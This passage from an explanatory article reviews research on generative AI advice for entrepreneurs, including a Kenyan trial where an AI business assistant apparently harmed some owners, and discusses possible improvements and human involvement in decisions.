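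*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviews 112 studies published between 2023 and July 2026. Much of this research measures outcomes such as idea quality, time saved or confidence, which may not translate into profit. On creative tasks, some studies found that people with less expertise gained the most.

Other studies in the review suggest why choosing is difficult. In an experiment by Kanis and others, people who used generative AI to evaluate start-ups experienced more information overload. D'Angelo and others found that entrepreneurs struggled with the volume of AI-generated information and could be impressed by detailed, coherent answers. The Kenyan owners received an average of about 24 suggestions each, so some may have fallen back on the most familiar ones. If so, an assistant that gave one well-chosen suggestion might do less harm than one that gave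 five. These studies are consistent with the Kenyan result but don't test it, because they didn't measure business earnings.

A newer model could help more by prompting owners for their costs, analysing the firm's accounts or flagging a discount that would wipe out the profit. Greater factual knowledge would not necessarily solve the problem. The researchers' article for managers recommends giving the assistant more information about the business and involving a person in important decisions.

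David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests human coaches can help people use AI advice, though he named no trial. He thinks the Kenyan assistant is "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting the great majority of users. The assistant cost a few dollars per person, compared with hundreds for most training programmes, so even a modest gain could justify the expense. But a cheap assistant can also spread quickly among the owners it harms, so a trial of the improved version should report results for those owners separately.
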